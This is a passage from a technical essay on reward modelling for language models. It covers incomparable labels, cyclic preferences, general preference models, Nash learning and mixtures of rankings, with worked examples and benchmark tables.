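Fitting the model is harder than fitting an ordinary reward model. With linear scores, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria no reasonable four-label model has a convex loss. In the worked example, the label "incomparable" fits leads of 2 and −2 very well, with a loss of 0.20, and it fits leads of −2 and 2 equally well. Halfway between them, where both leads are zero, the loss is 1.54, but a convex loss can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. Training may therefore settle on a poor fit. Drago and colleagues' accuracy guarantee for such a fit includes an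 error term that grows with the share of pairs the labeller calls incomparable, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce it.

This matters less for language models because their reward models are deep networks. Even the ordinary loss isn't convex in a deep network's weights, and developers still train these models successfully. Drago and colleagues also give a procedure that finds the exact best fit when there are two criteria and the scores depend linearly on a fixed set of features.

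A more serious limit remains with unlimited labels and perfect fitting. The four probabilities depend only on the sum of the leads and their spread, so any change to the scores that preserves both is invisible in the data. With two criteria, the developer can't tell which score is which, but reading a few examples should settle that. The scale of the conflict is harder to recover. These three descriptions of a pair give identical labels:

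| Conflict sensitivity $\gamma$ | Lead on accuracy | Lead on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 6 | −2 |

In the top row the first response dominates, and in the bottom row the criteria conflict. A developer who sets $\gamma$ too low will therefore see conflicts that aren't there. Drago and colleagues recommend erring towards setting it too high. This shrinks the conflicts, so the developer finds only the more balanced trade-offs. But with two criteria, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned scores is then also best for some weighting of the true ones.

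With three criteria, each score can also be a mixture of several criteria. Leads of 2, −2 and 0 have the same sum and spread as leads of 2.31, −1.15 and −1.15. Rotating the scores of all the responses together in this way leaves every label probability unchanged, so the score that a developer calls "format" may be part format and part accuracy. Drago and colleagues can still guarantee good policies when the weights are close to equal, and approximate ones when the weights are further from equal. They say the guarantees become vacuous beyond three criteria.

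The sum of the scores can be recovered for any number of criteria, but training a language model on that total discards the information about how often labellers called responses incomparable. The odds of "better" against "worse" are $e^{\sum\delta_k}$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with the sum as its score. Suppose labellers call A and B incomparable 95% of the time, and in the remaining 5% they pick a winner, favouring A for its accuracy four times out of five. Fitted to that pair alone, the model puts A's total ahead by $\log4\approx1.39$, the same gap as if labellers had been forced to pick a winner every time and had favoured A at the same rate.

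The only experiment is an illustration in a grid world, a 5-by-5 board where an agent moves between cells. The objectives were to reach a target in the bottom right corner, to reach the top row and, in a second version, to avoid obstacles. A simulated labeller compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step paths, using the model's own formula to draw its answers, and the researchers supplied the true $\gamma$. With two objectives, the learned scores closely matched the real ones, up to a constant. With three, part of the penalty for obstacles showed up in the other two scores, as the theory predicts. These results confirm the mathematics, but the experiment used no human labellers or language model. We don't know whether people would use the fourth label consistently, and Wang's doubts about an "incomparable" button fully apply here.

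### Predicting each pair without a score

Some researchers have dropped scores and instead train a model to predict which response in each pair wins. They usually do this to represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A single score can't represent such cycles because, as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it imposes a total order.

The simplest version is a network that reads the prompt and both responses and outputs the chance that the first one wins. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, name two drawbacks. The prediction can change with the order of the responses, and the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of responses. Their general preference model instead computes a short list of numbers for each response once, then combines the lists. With two numbers per response, $(a_i,b_i)$,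 the formula is

$$P(y_i\succ y_j)=\sigma\big(a_i b_j-b_i a_j\big)$$

If every $b$ equals 1, this is $\sigma(a_i-a_j)$, the Bradley-Terry model. Other values can produce a cycle. If each response is an arrow of length 1 from the same starting point, the expression in brackets is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second, measured anticlockwise. If A points at 0°, C at 120° and B at 240°, the angle from A to C, from C to B and from B to A is always 120°. Since $\sin120°\approx0.87$, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each 70% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit to this cycle gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) states that the model represents cycles when it has more than two numbers per response, but two are enough here.

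The full model uses several such pairs of numbers and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough of them it can reproduce any pattern of win probabilities. That includes the pattern which gave Bradley-Terry so much trouble, in which labellers nearly always prefer A to C and B to D and toss a coin otherwise. Put A and C in the first pair of numbers and B and D in the second:

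| Summary | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The formula gives 1 for A against C and for B against D, and 0 for every other pair. The model can multiply these values by 2.94, using a scale factor that depends on the prompt. A then beats C and B beats D 95% of the time, and the other pairs are even. Coin-toss labels therefore don't distort the comparisons that hold, at least with unlimited data.

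The reward model has only two outcomes for a pair, A wins or B wins, and their probabilities add up to one. Even odds therefore don't show whether the responses are equally good or incomparable. If labellers choose A for its accuracy 78% of the time, the model learns that A wins 78% of the time, but it can't record that this reflects a habit of deciding by accuracy.

The experiments mostly concern cycles. Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback. Their model predicted all the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model scored between 50% and 63%. Any ranking gets at least one of the three preferences in a three-way cycle wrong, so a model that gives each response a single score cannot exceed 67%. On RewardBench, whose pairs have a correct answer, the new model raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small Gemma model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger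 Llama model. These are the best results among four list lengths tested on the same benchmark, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

They then used both kinds of reward model to train Llama-3-8B over three rounds, once with an existing method called SPPO and once with their own, GPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the third round, with and without a correction for the length of the responses:

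| Size of the reward model, training method | Raw: Bradley-Terry | Raw: general | Corrected: Bradley-Terry | Corrected: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% |

The general model wins every raw comparison but loses all of them after correction. It also produces longer responses in all four settings, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. More expressive reward models may simply be better at learning that judges favor longer responses.

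*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example of three policies that form a cycle even though no two responses are incomparable. Every response has a value from 1 to 9, and the higher value always wins. The first policy produces responses with values of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 of the 9 possible match-ups.

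### Training without a score

A language model trained on pairwise predictions needs a new goal, because there is no reward to maximise. Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that each write a response and try to win the comparison:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the procedure as fitting the pairwise model to the comparisons and then solving the game.

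In the three-way cycle, a policy that always writes A loses 70% of its comparisons with one that always writes B. The equilibrium policy writes each summary a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any opponent.

The result for the coin-toss labels is more interesting. Suppose again that A beats C 95% of the time and B is even with both, and let $c$ be the probability that a policy writes C. Against an opponent that always writes A, it wins

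$$0.5-0.45\,c$$

of the time. Any policy that ever writes C therefore loses on average to that opponent, while every mixture of A and B wins at least half the time against everything. So the equilibrium rules out the dominated summary and leaves the choice between the other two open. Of all the methods that learn from forced picks, this comes closest to respecting the partial order.

The equilibrium can mix A and B only if labellers choose each exactly half the time. If they pick A 51% of the time, the only equilibrium is to always write A. A slight habit among labellers, or chance in a finite dataset, then determines which response the policy always writes. In versions of Nash learning that penalise drifting from the starting model, a small majority moves the policy only a little.

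*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proposes a gradual alternative. The method repeatedly samples a new response, favouring those that people prefer to the current one. A simple chain of this type would pick one of the other two summaries at random and switch to it with the probability that it wins. In the long run, it would spend 53% of its time on A, 33% on B and 13% on C. It would keep returning to C because B has a 50% chance of beating A, and C has a 50% chance of beating B. The money pump exploits this same route from A to B to C.

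### Several complete rankings at once

A mixture model explains the same data by several complete rankings, each with its own scores. If ranking $m$ applies with probability $\pi_m$ and gives response $i$ the score $s_i^{(m)}$, then, leaving out random guesses,

$$P(y_i\succ y_j)=\sum_m \pi_m\,\sigma\big(s_i^{(m)}-s_j^{(m)}\big)$$

A mixture of rankings can easily produce a cycle. If a third of the choices follow the ranking A, C, B, a third follow C, B, A, and a third follow B, A, C, then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each two thirds of the time. Every ranking contradicts at least one of these three preferences, so no mixture can make all three hold more than two thirds of the time, which rules out the 70% cycle above.

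For incomparability, the individual rankings are more useful than the combined probability. A developer can call one response better only if every ranking places it higher, which is a statistical form of the multi-utility idea. If the two rankings are A, C, B and B, A, C, this rule places A above C and leaves B unranked relative to both. A 50% prediction from a pairwise model doesn't contain this information.

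The number of rankings needed to fit a set of choices seems to vary widely. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings to language models' forced choices. Gemma 4 31B's choices required effectively one ranking for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. OLMo 3 7B's required nearly five for city populations, so extra rankings can reflect a model's confusion as easily as a conflict between values. People's choices in the moral dilemmas required about 2.6, but they came from many people, so the rankings may describe different groups rather than one undecided person.

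Chawla and colleagues also had far better data than reward modelling offers, with repeated choices for every pair of items. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered up to four rankings well and did worse with five. A developer with one label per pair from an unknown labeller would have to rely on the text of the responses to connect the labels, and Chawla and colleagues did not test whether that works.

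### Doesn't the model have to choose anyway?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still find it pointless. The tenant asked for a summary, and the language model will write either A or B whatever the reward model outputs, so the sceptic may ask why we shouldn't rank them in the first place.

Choosing doesn't require a complete ranking. According to Drago and colleagues, Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that when preferences are incomplete, a rational agent can choose any option that no other option beats. Suppose a developer samples eight summaries for each request, discards any that another summary dominates, and returns one of the rest. This procedure never ranks A against B. It could return the one to which the language model assigned the higher probability, or choose at random, and neither rule implies that the chosen summary is better.

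Standard training, by contrast, needs numerical rewards because it maximises their average. Completeness is one of the conditions under which a single reward can represent a goal, according to a 2023 result by Bowling, Martin and colleagues that Drago and colleagues cite. Small differences in reward can also have large effects. The best policy weights the old probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of only 0.5 for A makes A about 148 times likelier relative to B than before. A model that wrote the two equally often would then write A rather than B about 99% of the time, so a choice that could have gone either way would be repeated for nearly every user with a similar request.

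A developer could give every undominated response the same reward, which would leave the odds between A and B where they were before training. But whether a response is undominated depends on what other responses are possible. If the model later learns to write a summary that is accurate, complete and well formatted, A and B should both lose their top reward. The developer would therefore have to recompute the rewards as the model improves, which methods that compare fresh groups of responses already do.

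A weighted sum limits the damage, because with positive weights and accurate scores it never ranks a dominated response first. The weights only decide between responses such as A and B. Equal weights still make that decision, since rescaling accuracy from a 5-point to a 10-point scale doubles its influence. If neither the developer nor the user sets the weights, they will come from the scales of the scores or the labellers' habits.
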